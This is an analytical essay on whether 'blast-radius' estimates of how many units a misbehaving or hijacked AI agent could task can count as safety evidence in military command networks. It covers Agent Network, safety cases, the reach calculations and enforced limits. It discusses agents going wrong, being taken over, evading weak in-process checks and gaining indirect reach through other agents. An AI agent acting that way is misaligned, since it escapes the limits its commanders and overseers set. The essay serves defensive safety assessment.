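# Blast-radius estimates as safety evidence for AI agents in military command networks

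## What a blast-radius estimate measures and what a safety case must show

A blast-radius estimate is a figure for how much of a military force one compromised or misbehaving part of its command network could set in motion. The term comes from explosives, and engineers use it for the share of a system that a single fault can damage. A command network is the set of linked systems that carry a force's orders, targets and status reports. Armed forces have begun to add AI agents to these networks. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and acts through software tools over many steps. An enemy may take over an agent, or the agent may go wrong on its own, and in both cases the officers responsible for it would want to know how far the effects could spread.

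It is harder to say whether the same estimate can count as evidence of safety. A force that wants to run an agent needs grounds for a formal claim that the agent is safe enough for the job. On one view, a sound and sufficiently low estimate provides those grounds. On the opposing view, only limits on authority that the agent cannot change can provide them, and an estimate at best helps engineers decide where to set those limits.

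### Agent Network

The question currently arises with Agent Network, which the US Department of Defense (now called the Department of War by the Trump administration) launched on 25 June 2026. According to the department's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, software agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The department's Chief Digital and AI Office leads the work with the Pacific, Southern and European Commands. The trade news site MeriTalk reports that the first uses are military decision-making and predictive targeting, and that the department wants one common network of agents to replace the tools that each unit builds for itself.

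The most notable contractors are Lumbra, which makes software that coordinates agents, and Palantir, whose command-and-control work underlies the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and may have about 80,000 now, if Palantir is right that the number doubles every six months. A common network that grew out of software the Joint Staff and the combatant commands already use could put each agent a few steps from many units.

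The department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Its strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 describes a broader scope, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (Department of War, 2026), where the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it. Both statements can be true, because a commander may approve every strike and still choose only among options that an agent composed from data it picked. Human approval therefore reduces the harm an agent can cause only to the extent that commanders actually reject bad options, and a press release cannot establish how often they do.

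In his memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model's behavior matches what its operators intend. He listed test and evaluation and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and he ordered a monthly board with the power to waive requirements not set by statute. The argument for this approach is that rivals are racing too, and that field trials expose faults within days that a long review might miss. That argument is reasonable for a tool that drafts reports, but a fault in an agent near the kill chain may already have caused a unit to move by the time a field trial exposes it.

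Little news of the project has appeared since June. On 20 October, Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) still described it as an effort to develop and test agents, and no test result, fielding date or safety case appears to have become public by then. The article mainly covered another programme, ECHOTRIBBLE, through which Army Cyber Command seeks agents that attack enemy computers and that, according to the project page, "must operate with minimal human oversight". The command describes its current practice more cautiously. In MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said that a human currently safeguards all of its agents' work, and that the command decides daily and weekly which tasks to let agents do alone.

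The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and published its findings on 14 October. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most of the officials had taken at least first steps to follow the department's six responsible-AI tenets, but four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that teaches the tenets had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and the survey relied on officials' accounts without testing any system. The findings still suggest a shortage of the staff who would have to produce safety evidence for a military agent.

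### Command reach

A blast-radius estimate tries to measure a node's command reach, which is the set of units that would act on a tasking that starts from that node. Command reach is narrower than network reachability, which requires only that a message can pass between two machines.

A system's network connections can differ greatly from its command reach. A supply server may exchange messages with a gun battery's computer all day and have no power to make a gun fire, because the battery's software treats everything from that server as stock data. Conversely, a planning tool may have no connection to any drone and still have every drone in its command reach, because an order service accepts its plans and the drones obey the order service. A tasking passes from one system to the next because the receiver trusts the sender, and that trust often depends on permissions, habits and standing procedures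 that a scan of the network's connections will not show.

A blast-radius estimate requires a dependency model, which maps nodes, links, permissions and trust relations. The figure may be calculated from this map or measured in an exercise in which testers send false taskings from a node and count the units that respond. Drawing the map is a large job for a department with many agents. Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* (2026) cites an unnamed Pentagon source who said staff built over 100,000 agents within five weeks of getting a tool for the purpose, though these were general office agents for work such as drafting reports and analysing images. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, a defence official from outside the Agent Network programme said that just keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

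A blast-radius estimate assumes that the node has already failed or come under hostile control, so it does not measure how likely that is. A very reliable agent and a very unreliable one have the same command reach if they have the same position and permissions.

A blast-radius estimate also counts units, not harm. Twelve drones that fly home on a false order and twelve that attack a friendly convoy add the same amount to the estimate. An analyst can weight the units by the damage each could do, but someone then has to defend the weights as well.

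A blast-radius estimate also depends on the kind of failure the analyst assumes. A planning agent with a software fault may send a malformed order that the next system rejects. An adaptive adversary, who studies the defence and changes method in response, would use the same agent to send a well-formed order when the staff expect one. More units would act in the second case, even though the agent and its network links are the same.

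### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and industries from carmaking to healthcare followed. More recently, developers of advanced AI have adopted the idea for their own models.

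*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts that most safety cases now share. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence is a test result, simulation, set of records or other artefact that establishes facts. The argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim and explains why these facts give reason to believe it. A safety case usually has one top claim, such as that the agent is acceptably safe to plan supply flights in a given theatre, and a tree of narrower claims beneath it. An assurance claim is any of these claims that evidence is meant to establish.

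People most often leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose that testers tried for a week to pass a false order through a planning agent and failed. Their failure supports the claim that an enemy could not do so only if the testers were about as skilled as the enemy, the tested version is the one in service, and a week was long enough. Each of those conditions needs its own support. Feakins and colleagues found the argument missing from a published AI safety case, which rested its claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack directly on evidence. A safety case that used a blast-radius figure as direct support for the claim "the agent is safe" would have the same defect.

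A safety case's stated use and setting matter as much as its claim. A case that assumes a human checks every output does not apply to the same agent once the human checks less, and Eubank's command expects to reduce human oversight gradually. The system may also change. Lee and colleagues point out that a conventional safety case assumes a configuration that stays fixed after approval, whereas the owner of an AI application often depends on a model that an outside company updates. In the January memorandum, Hegseth made rapid model updates policy, with the aim of deploying the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. On that schedule, a safety case would need rechecking about as often as the models change, unless it rested on something that does not change with them.

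Someone also has to accept the safety case, and the UK Ministry of Defence provides the clearest military example. Under its standard on safety management for defence systems, Def Stan 00-56, the supplier provides the argument and evidence, and the ministry, which will carry the risk once the system is in service, decides whether they are good enough. In 2024 the ministry added a directive on dependable AI in defence, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), and an agent bound for a British command network would have to comply with both. Assessors, meaning any person, team or tool that produces or checks the evidence, sit between the supplier and the ministry. Lee and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for civilian AI, in which developers build the case, government bodies or accredited third parties validate it, and a registry keeps the approved versions for later audit.

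The American announcement of Agent Network promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" but does not mention a safety case or a body that would accept one. The nearest existing checkpoint is the authority to operate, the security approval a system needs before it may run on the department's networks. Approval can take up to 18 months, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), and the department is reviewing the process to speed it up.

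People who work on safety cases disagree about how the AI industry uses them. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older engineering tradition, object that AI developers write the case at the end, arguing that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing alarming. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, with testing as one step among many. They want the safety case to begin with development and continue until the system is retired. Otherwise, they warn, it becomes "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made.

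Other critics would drop safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues read the British ministry's 1997 standards as asking only for a single compelling case, after which testing can stop. Feakins and colleagues call that reading questionable and point to the ministry's documents on managing a capability through its whole life. They seem right on this point, since a case that lapses when the system changes cannot be made just once. Greenblatt's worry is harder to dismiss, because an author whose task is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence. Correcting that bias depends on how independent and able the assessors are.

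Safety engineers have traditionally dealt with accidents and security engineers with attackers, and Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have mostly stayed separate despite efforts to join them. A blast-radius estimate that covers both a misbehaving agent and a hijacked one belongs to both fields, so the ministry or command that accepts it has to decide which field's standard of proof applies. The choice matters because failure rates from past service are reasonable evidence about accidents but poor evidence about an enemy who has not yet attacked.

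### Three things a safety case might claim about an agent

The top-level claim in an agent's safety case can be that the agent cannot do the harm, that something prevents it from doing the harm, or that it will not do the harm. These three categories come from a 2024 framework by Clymer and colleagues, which also had a fourth for cases that rely on the judgement of trusted AI advisers.

"Cannot" is a claim about ability. A planning agent that cannot compose a valid fire mission will not cause one, whatever its permissions and whoever controls it. Evidence that an agent lacks an ability comes from tests in which assessors try hard to elicit it. Such a claim weakens as models improve, so it will not hold for long when models are replaced every 30 days.

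"Is prevented" is a claim about the agent's surroundings. The agent may be able to compose the fire mission, but something outside it stops the mission from taking effect. The strongest form of this claim relies on an enforced limit, a bound on what an agent can cause, imposed by a mechanism that the agent cannot alter. Such a limit may restrict access, so that the agent never gets a connection or a credential for the fire-control system. Or it may restrict actuation, so that the agent can send any order but only certain orders take effect. Limits on actuation are usually applied by a gate, a component that every order must pass through. Evidence for this kind of claim covers how the mechanism works, whether any path bypasses it, and what happened when people attacked it.

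"Will not" is a claim about disposition: the agent has the ability and the opportunity to do the harm but does not, because of how its developers trained it. Assessors support this claim with records of behaviour and, where they can, with studies of the model's internal workings. The claim is especially weak in a command network, because an enemy can cause harm through an agent that has no bad dispositions of its own, either by feeding it false intelligence or by taking control of it.

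Lee and colleagues similarly sort claims into assertion-based, constraint-based and capability-based types. The last two correspond roughly to "is prevented" and "cannot". They note that the types may overlap in a real safety case, and for agents they certainly do. In ordinary speech, an agent with no credential for the fire-control system is both unable to use it and prevented from using it. The difference becomes clear when conditions change. A better model may be enough to overcome a lack of skill, but the agent will still lack the credential until somebody issues one or the agent steals one.

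A blast-radius estimate fits none of the three neatly. It assumes that the agent has misbehaved, so it cannot support "will not", and it does not test the agent's skill. It can support a claim that if this agent goes wrong, no more than a given number of units will act on its taskings. That is closest to "is prevented", but it limits the harm instead of ruling it out. Whether a command should accept that limit depends on what keeps the number low. If a gate refuses all but a few orders, the estimate reflects the gate's effect. If the links happen to be unreliable, or crews have so far tended to query strange orders, the estimate depends on conditions that may not last.

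### A small network to work with

In an invented example, a force has 20 units, 12 drones and 8 guns. A planning agent drafts taskings and sends them to an order service, the software that turns approved taskings into orders. The order service passes orders to a drone control station, which flies all the drones, and to a fire-control system, which directs all the guns. The agent has no direct link to either of those systems.

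| Link | Probability that a bad tasking gets through | Units at the far end |
|---|---|---|
| Planning agent to order service | 0.5 | none directly |
| Order service to drone control station | 0.4 | 12 drones |
| Order service to fire-control system | 0.1 | 8 guns |

Each probability is the chance of passing a link, given that the planning agent has gone wrong or an enemy has taken control of it, and that the bad order has reached the start of that link. So 0.4 is the chance that the drone control station acts on a bad order that the order service has already accepted. A station that accepts an order passes it to all its units, and each station accepts or rejects orders independently of the other.

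The numbers measure very different things. The 0.5 on the first link would include any commander's review of the agent's plans, so it partly measures how often a tired officer approves a bad one. The drone control station might accept most of what the order service sends without checking it, while gun crews might confirm each mission by voice, which would explain the gap between 0.4 and 0.1. The network currently has no enforced limits. If the force wanted to install a gate against the planning agent, the order service would be the natural place, because every tasking from the agent must pass through it.

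## The case that measured reach can support a safety claim

An officer who approves an agent for a command network takes responsibility for what happens if the agent fails. No developer can promise that it never will, because models make mistakes and enemies steal credentials, so the officer has to ask how bad a failure would be. A record of good behaviour is a poor guide to that, because an agent that has drafted ten thousand sound taskings may be able to move two units with its first bad one, or the whole force. A blast-radius estimate addresses the question directly by estimating how much a failure could affect.

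Supporters of using such an estimate as safety evidence can also point to how assessors produce it. An assessor who sends false taskings from a node, or builds the dependency model from live permissions, describes the network as built, whereas design documents describe the intended network. In the worked network, the documents may say that the planning agent only drafts taskings. If its account on the order service also has permission to approve them, a test can reveal that permission even though the documents omit it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) draws a similar lesson from an incident in which one failure could reach both a database and the data meant for its recovery. In Jarmak's account, blast radius depends on what an agent can actually do, and a warning in the agent's prompt does not reduce it.

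A blast-radius estimate is also a number, so a command can compare its value before and after changing a permission, or use it to choose between two safeguards that cost the same. A written list of risks is harder to use in this way. In a Government Accountability Office survey reported by KJZZ, six of the ten project officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. An approving officer who knows only that risks exist cannot tell whether a failure would send two drones astray or all of them.

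### Directive 3000.09 and the consequences of failure

US policy already addresses the consequences of failure, at least for weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons are robust enough to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures". It also requires designers to match safeguards, such as cybersecurity and anti-tamper mechanisms, to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or of interference by unauthorised people. A blast-radius estimate is evidence about the consequences of failure but not its probability. It applies whether the agent goes wrong or an enemy takes it over, so it covers both of the causes that the directive addresses.

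The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before fielding, except for some defensive and non-lethal kinds. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. The military departments must also watch for changes that call for more testing. Measuring a system's reach before and after a change would give whoever reviews it a basis for judging whether the change is too large. The directive does not set an acceptable level of reach, but it makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

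A planning agent may fall outside the directive, which excludes cyberspace capabilities and systems that are not weapon systems. The directive also exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review. An agent that proposes options to a commander could avoid that review on either ground, even if every armed drone in the theatre is within its command reach. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system. Under that definition, the officials who approve a targeting agent would have to consider the consequences of its failure, as they now do for a missile.

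The definition may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which requires the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A summary in Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that the update should ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, and that commanders at every level remain personally accountable for the memorandum's obligations. A commander who is personally accountable for an agent has a strong reason to want an estimate of the effects it could cause. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in late July. The deadline passed in early September, but the department does not appear to have published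 a revision by early December, so the 2023 version remains the one to work from.

### How to calculate an estimate

*Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (Tyagi and Murugesan, 2025) shows how the calculation works for ransomware, malicious software that spreads through a network and locks its files. It estimates how much of a company's network an intruder could take over. Tyagi and Murugesan work for ColorTokens, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

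The calculation starts with a table of links. A link from one machine to another counts only if the network's policy permits a service between them and a scan finds that service running on the receiving machine, so the result reflects the network as built.

Each service then gets a weight between 0 and 1, the chance that an intruder who arrives through it can move on to another machine. In one of the paper's examples, a remote-desktop service, which lets a person operate a machine from afar, has a weight of 0.9, an ordinary database port 0.2 and a web port 0.1. If a link carries several services, the method treats their chances as independent, so weights of 0.9 and 0.2 combine to 1 − (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.92.

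Next comes the repeated matrix multiplication. Let P be a table that holds, for every pair of nodes, the probability found so far that an intruder at node i reaches node j, and let W be the table of link weights. Each round extends every known route by one link:

new Pᵢⱼ = 1 − (1 − Pᵢⱼ) × ∏ₘ (1 − Pᵢₘ × Wₘⱼ)

Here m is any node that could be the last stop before j, and ∏ₘ multiplies the bracketed terms for all such nodes. The product Pᵢₘ × Wₘⱼ is the chance of reaching m and then crossing from m to j, and the rest of the formula combines these products into the chance that at least one route to j succeeds.

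The blast-radius estimate is the mean of all entries in the final table, including the diagonal, where every entry is 1 because a node always reaches itself. In Tyagi and Murugesan's example of a web server, an application server and a database, the nine entries sum to 6.3 when routes of up to two links are counted, which gives an estimate of 70%. An intruder who starts at a random machine would therefore compromise 70% of the network on average, counting the starting machine. The computation grows with the cube of the number of nodes and suits graphics processors, so a command could feasibly recalculate the estimate whenever it changes a permission.

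An assessor who borrows the method has to decide whether to count the first link's probability. The formal rule treats that link as certain to succeed, but another of the paper's examples multiplies the probabilities of both links in a two-link route to get 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The formal rule would give the same route 0.2. In a command network, the first link may include a commander's review, so leaving out its probability would discard information.

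The number of rounds also matters because the formula adds the same route again in every extra round. In the three-machine example, a third round raises the chance of getting from the web server to the database from 0.3 to 0.51, even though no three-link route exists. The paper's own upper bound is still 0.3. With enough rounds, every reachable entry approaches 1 regardless of the weights. The extra rounds would make sense only if each stood for a fresh attempt by the attacker. An assessor who wants the chance for a single attempt should count each route once.

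There is little evidence that such estimates predict real attacks. The paper's abstract refers to several anonymised company networks, but its evidence section describes only one, in which remote-desktop links joined nearly every pair of machines and an application-specific service joined few. Tyagi and Murugesan call this a qualitative example rather than a statistical study, and they do not compare any estimate with how far an actual intruder got. Their work better supports using the calculation to rank links by importance than relying on any particular percentage.

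### Three figures for the worked network

The worked network has at most one route between any two nodes, so the agent's probability of reaching a node is the product of the probabilities along the route to it. The agent reaches the order service with probability 0.5, the drone control station with 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the fire-control system with 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

| From | To planning agent | To order service | To drone control station | To fire-control system |
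|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning agent | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Order service | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Drone control station | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fire-control system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An assessor can draw three different figures from this table, each of which could be called the blast radius. The expected number of units tasked by one bad order from the agent is 0.2 × 12 + 0.05 × 8 = 2.8 of 20. The network-wide mean, Tyagi and Murugesan's measure, is 5.25 / 16, or 33%. The worst case is all 20 units, because a route leads from the agent to every drone and every gun.

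The expected figure of 2.8 units could support a claim about this agent's average effect. An officer can use it to rank the agent against others, or multiply it by a failure rate if someone has measured one. It is misleading as a description of a single incident, because exactly 2.8 units can never act. If the two stations accept or reject orders independently, the chance is 76% that no unit acts, 4% that only the 8 guns act, 19% that only the 12 drones act and 1% that all 20 act. A commander worried about a large failure would learn more from the 20% chance that 12 or more units act.

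The network-wide mean could support a claim about the network, such as that it has become more tightly segmented since last year. It tells an officer little about the agent, because it averages over all four starting points and counts systems instead of units. The diagonal accounts for 25 of its 33 percentage points, so the mean would still be 25% if the force cut every link. It would also fall to 25% if the force added a fifth system with no connections to the others, although the agent could still task the same units. Tyagi and Murugesan's companion measure leaves out the diagonal and comes to 10% for the worked network.

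The worst case could support a claim that no more than a given number of units will ever act on the agent's taskings. It is the easiest of the three measures to defend because it requires only the dependency model, not probabilities. In the worked network, however, the worst case is 20 units, which is the whole force, so it offers no reassurance.

The expected figure and the chances behind it are only as accurate as the link probabilities. A command could measure these in an exercise, but a small exercise gives only a rough estimate. Suppose testers send 20 false fire missions from the order service and the fire-control system acts on two. The best estimate for that link is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. Across that interval, the expected number of units would range from about 2.5 to 3.7, which may be precise enough for planning, but the chance that all 20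 units act would range from about 0.2% to 6%. Testers would need about 300 rejections in a row to show with the same confidence that a link passes fewer than 1% of bad orders.

The stations may also fail together. Tyagi and Murugesan acknowledge that their method assumes independent routes and that a single stolen credential could break this assumption. If the fire-control system accepted bad orders only when the drone control station did too, the expected number would stay at 2.8, but the chance of all 20 units acting would rise from 2% to 5%. The method could therefore get the average right and still understate the chance of the worst incidents by more than half.

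### Comparing the network before and after a change

The case for measured reach is strongest when a command must choose between changes. Suppose the force could either make drone operators confirm each order by voice, as the gun crews do, or give commanders more time to review the agent's plans. If voice confirmation cut the drone link from 0.4 to 0.1, the expected number of units would fall from 2.8 to 1.0. If more review time cut the first link from 0.5 to 0.25, the number would fall to 1.4. On these numbers, voice confirmation is the better choice, provided the two cost about the same.

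Some errors in the estimate do not affect this kind of comparison. If tired officers approve every bad plan, the first link should be 1 instead of 0.5, and the expected number of units tasked is 5.6 before voice confirmation and 2.0 after it. Both figures have doubled, so the reduction is still 64%. The error would falsify a claim that the agent will task fewer than three units on average without voice confirmation, but not a claim that voice confirmation removes about two-thirds of the expected reach.

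The choice of figure also matters here. Voice confirmation and better review would each lower the network-wide mean from 33% to about 30%, so an officer who looked only at the mean would see almost no difference between them. Both would leave the worst case at 20.

Measured reach also has an advantage when a command changes its models often, as it may have to under the January memorandum's aim of deploying the newest ones within 30 days of their public release. An assessor can learn little about a new model from a record of the old one's behaviour, but the new model has the same account, permissions and place in the network, so it could reach the same units. The probabilities might change, because a better model could write a more convincing bad order. The assessor would therefore need to check the first link again but could leave the rest of the dependency model alone.

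Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, that no one can quantify an agent's risk in advance. They rely on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no general procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will do something forbidden. Their example is an agent with permission to read email, which may summarise meeting notes or extract password-reset links depending on what the emails contain.

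This objection applies to predictions of what an agent will do, whereas a blast-radius estimate assumes that the agent has already done the wrong thing and identifies which other systems would comply. The worked network has three such systems, and an assessor can examine each one. The objection still has some force if the order service is itself an AI agent, because its response to a bad tasking then depends on a model's judgement. Testers could still sample its responses, but they could not prove how it would respond to every tasking.

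Shi and colleagues' scheme also uses a measure of consequences. Software divides a trust score for the agent's current information and plan by a score for how destructive the proposed action could be. It allows the action if the ratio is high, requires a person to confirm it if the ratio is middling, and blocks it if the ratio is low. Command reach could supply part of the destructiveness score. If that score rose in proportion to the number of units, a tasking that could move 20 units would need ten times the trust score of one that could move two.

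### Direct and effective radius

The planning agent in the worked network has no permission to command a drone or a gun, so a reviewer who checked only its own permissions would record a reach of zero. However, a bad tasking could move all 20 units through the order service. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, develops this distinction between an agent's permissions and its reach for companies that run many agents. The established rule in computer security is least privilege, under which each account holds only the permissions its task requires. Parisel argues that this rule is insufficient for agents, because several agents with modest permissions can combine into something no reviewer approved.

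Parisel places a company's resources in a tree, from the whole organisation at the top to single records at the bottom. The distance between two actions depends on the smallest branch that contains the resources for both. If that branch lies D levels below the top, the distance is 1/2^(2D+1), multiplied by a factor between 1 and 2 for sensitive resources. Before that factor is applied, the distance quadruples with each level up the tree. An agent's direct radius is the greatest distance between any two actions it may take itself. Its effective radius also includes the actions of every agent it can influence.

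In this model, one agent influences another if the distance between their actions reaches a threshold, which the owner of the security policy chooses, and the first agent can either write to something the second reads or exchange messages with it. Parisel counts a message channel in both directions because a reply can carry a hostile instruction back to the sender.

In the paper's example, one agent can write to the wire-transfer records and to a queue that authorises signing. Both belong to the finance division, two levels down, so the agent's direct radius is 1.75 × 1/32, or about 0.055. A second agent reads that queue and can also access a release manifest in the engineering division. The smallest branch that contains both finance and engineering is one level higher, so the first agent's effective radius is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.219. This is four times its direct radius because it can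 influence the second agent, even though its own permissions have not changed.

Both agents stay well within the example's limit of 0.5, but Parisel's method still flags them. An approval in the signing queue can release the manifest, so the first agent can authorise access that the second agent then uses. The method catches this with a separate rule about who can approve what. A command that tested only for a maximum radius could miss the same kind of problem.

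Parisel's radius cannot replace the expected number of units because it measures how widely permissions spread across an organisation. Reading a record and deleting it are therefore at distance zero from each other. The method treats every chain of influence as a possible route, but this does not mean that an agent at one end can command an agent at the other. It also has no label for physical safety. All the values come from an invented company. Parisel presents the method as a way to find arrangements that deserve review.

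The distinction between direct and effective reach still applies in a command network. An assessor could calculate command reach once for the agent's own permissions and again with every agent that reads its output included. The second calculation matters most in a shared network such as Agent Network, where many agents may read one another's output. If a supply agent used the planning agent's drafts to decide where to send trucks, the trucks would count toward the planning agent's command reach, even though that agent never sends a tasking to a truck.

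### The strongest claim a correct dependency model would allow

If the dependency model listed every link, permission and habit of trust in the example network, and its probabilities were right, an assessor could make a claim about what happens when the planning agent goes wrong or an enemy takes control of it. A single bad tasking would have a 77% chance of moving no units and a 20% chance of moving 12 or more. The approving officer could weigh that, along with separate evidence of how often agents of this kind fail, against the agent's usefulness. The claim would cover only one tasking and would depend on officers and crews continuing to behave as they did when the assessors measured them.

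A correct model of the network could support a firmer claim if the network had fewer routes. Tyagi and Murugesan show that where an ordinary map has no route, their probability is zero whatever the weights. If the order service had no link to the fire-control system, and no other route existed, the worst case would fall from 20 units to 12. The assessor could then claim that no gun will act on a tasking that starts from the planning agent. That claim would hold for any model inside the agent, any enemy in control of it and any number of attempts, until somebody added a link or granted a permission that created a new route.

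## The case that only enforced limits can support a safety claim

If an assessor can show that the planning agent has no route to any gun, the assessor does not need to know how often the agent goes wrong, how tired the officers are or how carefully the gun crews check their orders. Supporters of enforced limits want every safety claim about an agent to hold regardless of such facts. In their view, a claim that depends on a forecast of the agent's behaviour cannot justify running the agent in a command network, however reassuring the forecast.

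The argument starts from how little an assessor can know about a large model. The planning agent could draft millions of taskings, and nobody can list which ones it will draft after a model update, under an unusual workload or under an enemy's control. An estimate has to assign a number to that uncertainty, even if the number is part of a link probability. A limit that holds for every tasking the agent could emit makes the number unnecessary. If the order service refuses every tasking for more than three units, it refuses one for twelve whether a software fault, a forged intelligence report or a hostile operator produced it. Coded locks on nuclear weapons similarly do not rely on the intentions of whoever holds the weapon.

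*Design for Validation*, a paper on flight-critical electronics, recommends designing a system so that its reliability does not directly depend on quantities nobody can determine accurately. An agent's rate of misbehaviour is such a quantity.

A check that the agent's own process can overwrite does not count as an enforced limit. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that four widely used open-source agents all enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. Some limits on agents failed in 2026, but the argument is about what a limit could prove if it worked as designed.

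### What a clean test record can show

The alternative is to test the agent many times and infer from a clean record that it rarely fails. Suppose it drafts n test plans without one bad tasking. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons, for samples above 30, as a reminder that a complication they had never seen could still happen.

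Three hundred clean trials therefore support an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. An agent that drafted 50 taskings a day and failed at that rate would produce a bad one every two days. If each bad tasking reached an average of 2.8 units, the clean record could not rule out an average of 1.4 units a day acting on bad orders. Testers would need 30,000 clean trials to lower the bound to 0.01%, which would take 300 days at 100 trials a day. The January memorandum allows 30 days for a new model, which is enough for 3,000 trials at that pace and, if all are clean, a bound of 0.1%.

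*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines how much confidence failure-free operation can justify in the most critical software. The most often quoted requirement was the one for civil aircraft, fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The paper shows that an observer with no prior opinion who sees a system run for t₀ hours without a failure should put the chance of a further t failure-free hours at t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, a system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a one in ten chance of lasting another 9,000. To expect a median of a billion hours before the next failure, the observer would have to see a billion failure-free hours.

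An observer may start with more confidence, for example from knowing how engineers built the system, but then most of the final confidence comes from that knowledge and little from the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants to end up believing that the median time to failure is a million hours but will test for only a thousand. That observer has to hold essentially the same belief before the test begins.

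Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose from about 289 to 1,054 between the 40th and the 130th failure, a factor of 3.6, while total testing time grew by a factor of 11.7. Testing tends to find the frequent faults first, and the rare ones that remain take longer and longer to appear.

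All of these bounds hold only for the conditions tested. Littlewood and Strigini warn that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and they knew of no way to carry a reliability figure from one environment to another. Peacetime trials on a training range therefore support claims only about those conditions. An enemy can also look for inputs the testers never tried.

Fast simulation answers part of this objection. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accepted that faster computers had made very long test runs feasible, and denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can establish. They added that longer runs shift the doubt to the test equipment, such as whether the program that marks the results can be trusted. A force could perhaps run its planning agent through three million simulated sessions in a month. If none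 failed, the force would have a bound of one failure in a million sessions, but only for an agent working inside the simulator.

### How the Pentagon's safety standard treats software

American military programmes already assess software hazards differently from hardware hazards. *MIL-STD-882E*, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, normally has analysts rate a hazard by the severity and probability of the accident it could cause. For software, the standard rejects relying on those two measures alone. Its section 4.4, as quoted by LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, describes the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" to determine and rules out basing it on historical data. The section calls for combining severity with the degree of control the software exercises.

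For each hazard, an analyst places the software in one of five control categories: autonomous, semi-autonomous, redundant fault-tolerant, influential, and no safety impact. The category and the hazard's severity determine a criticality index, which sets how much work the developers must do. For the most critical index, they must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. The next index down does not require code analysis. If the developers do not complete the required work, the programme assigns the hazard a risk level based on that omission. If they do, analysts use the results to reassess the hazard.

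Analysts often go further when they draw a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into an accident. They typically set the software's failure probability to 1 and look for what else would prevent the accident. In the worked network, they would assume, as a blast-radius estimate does, that the planning agent has already drafted the bad tasking. They would also assume that the order service, the drone control station and the fire-control system accept whatever arrives, wherever software makes those decisions. The expected reach would then be 20 units.

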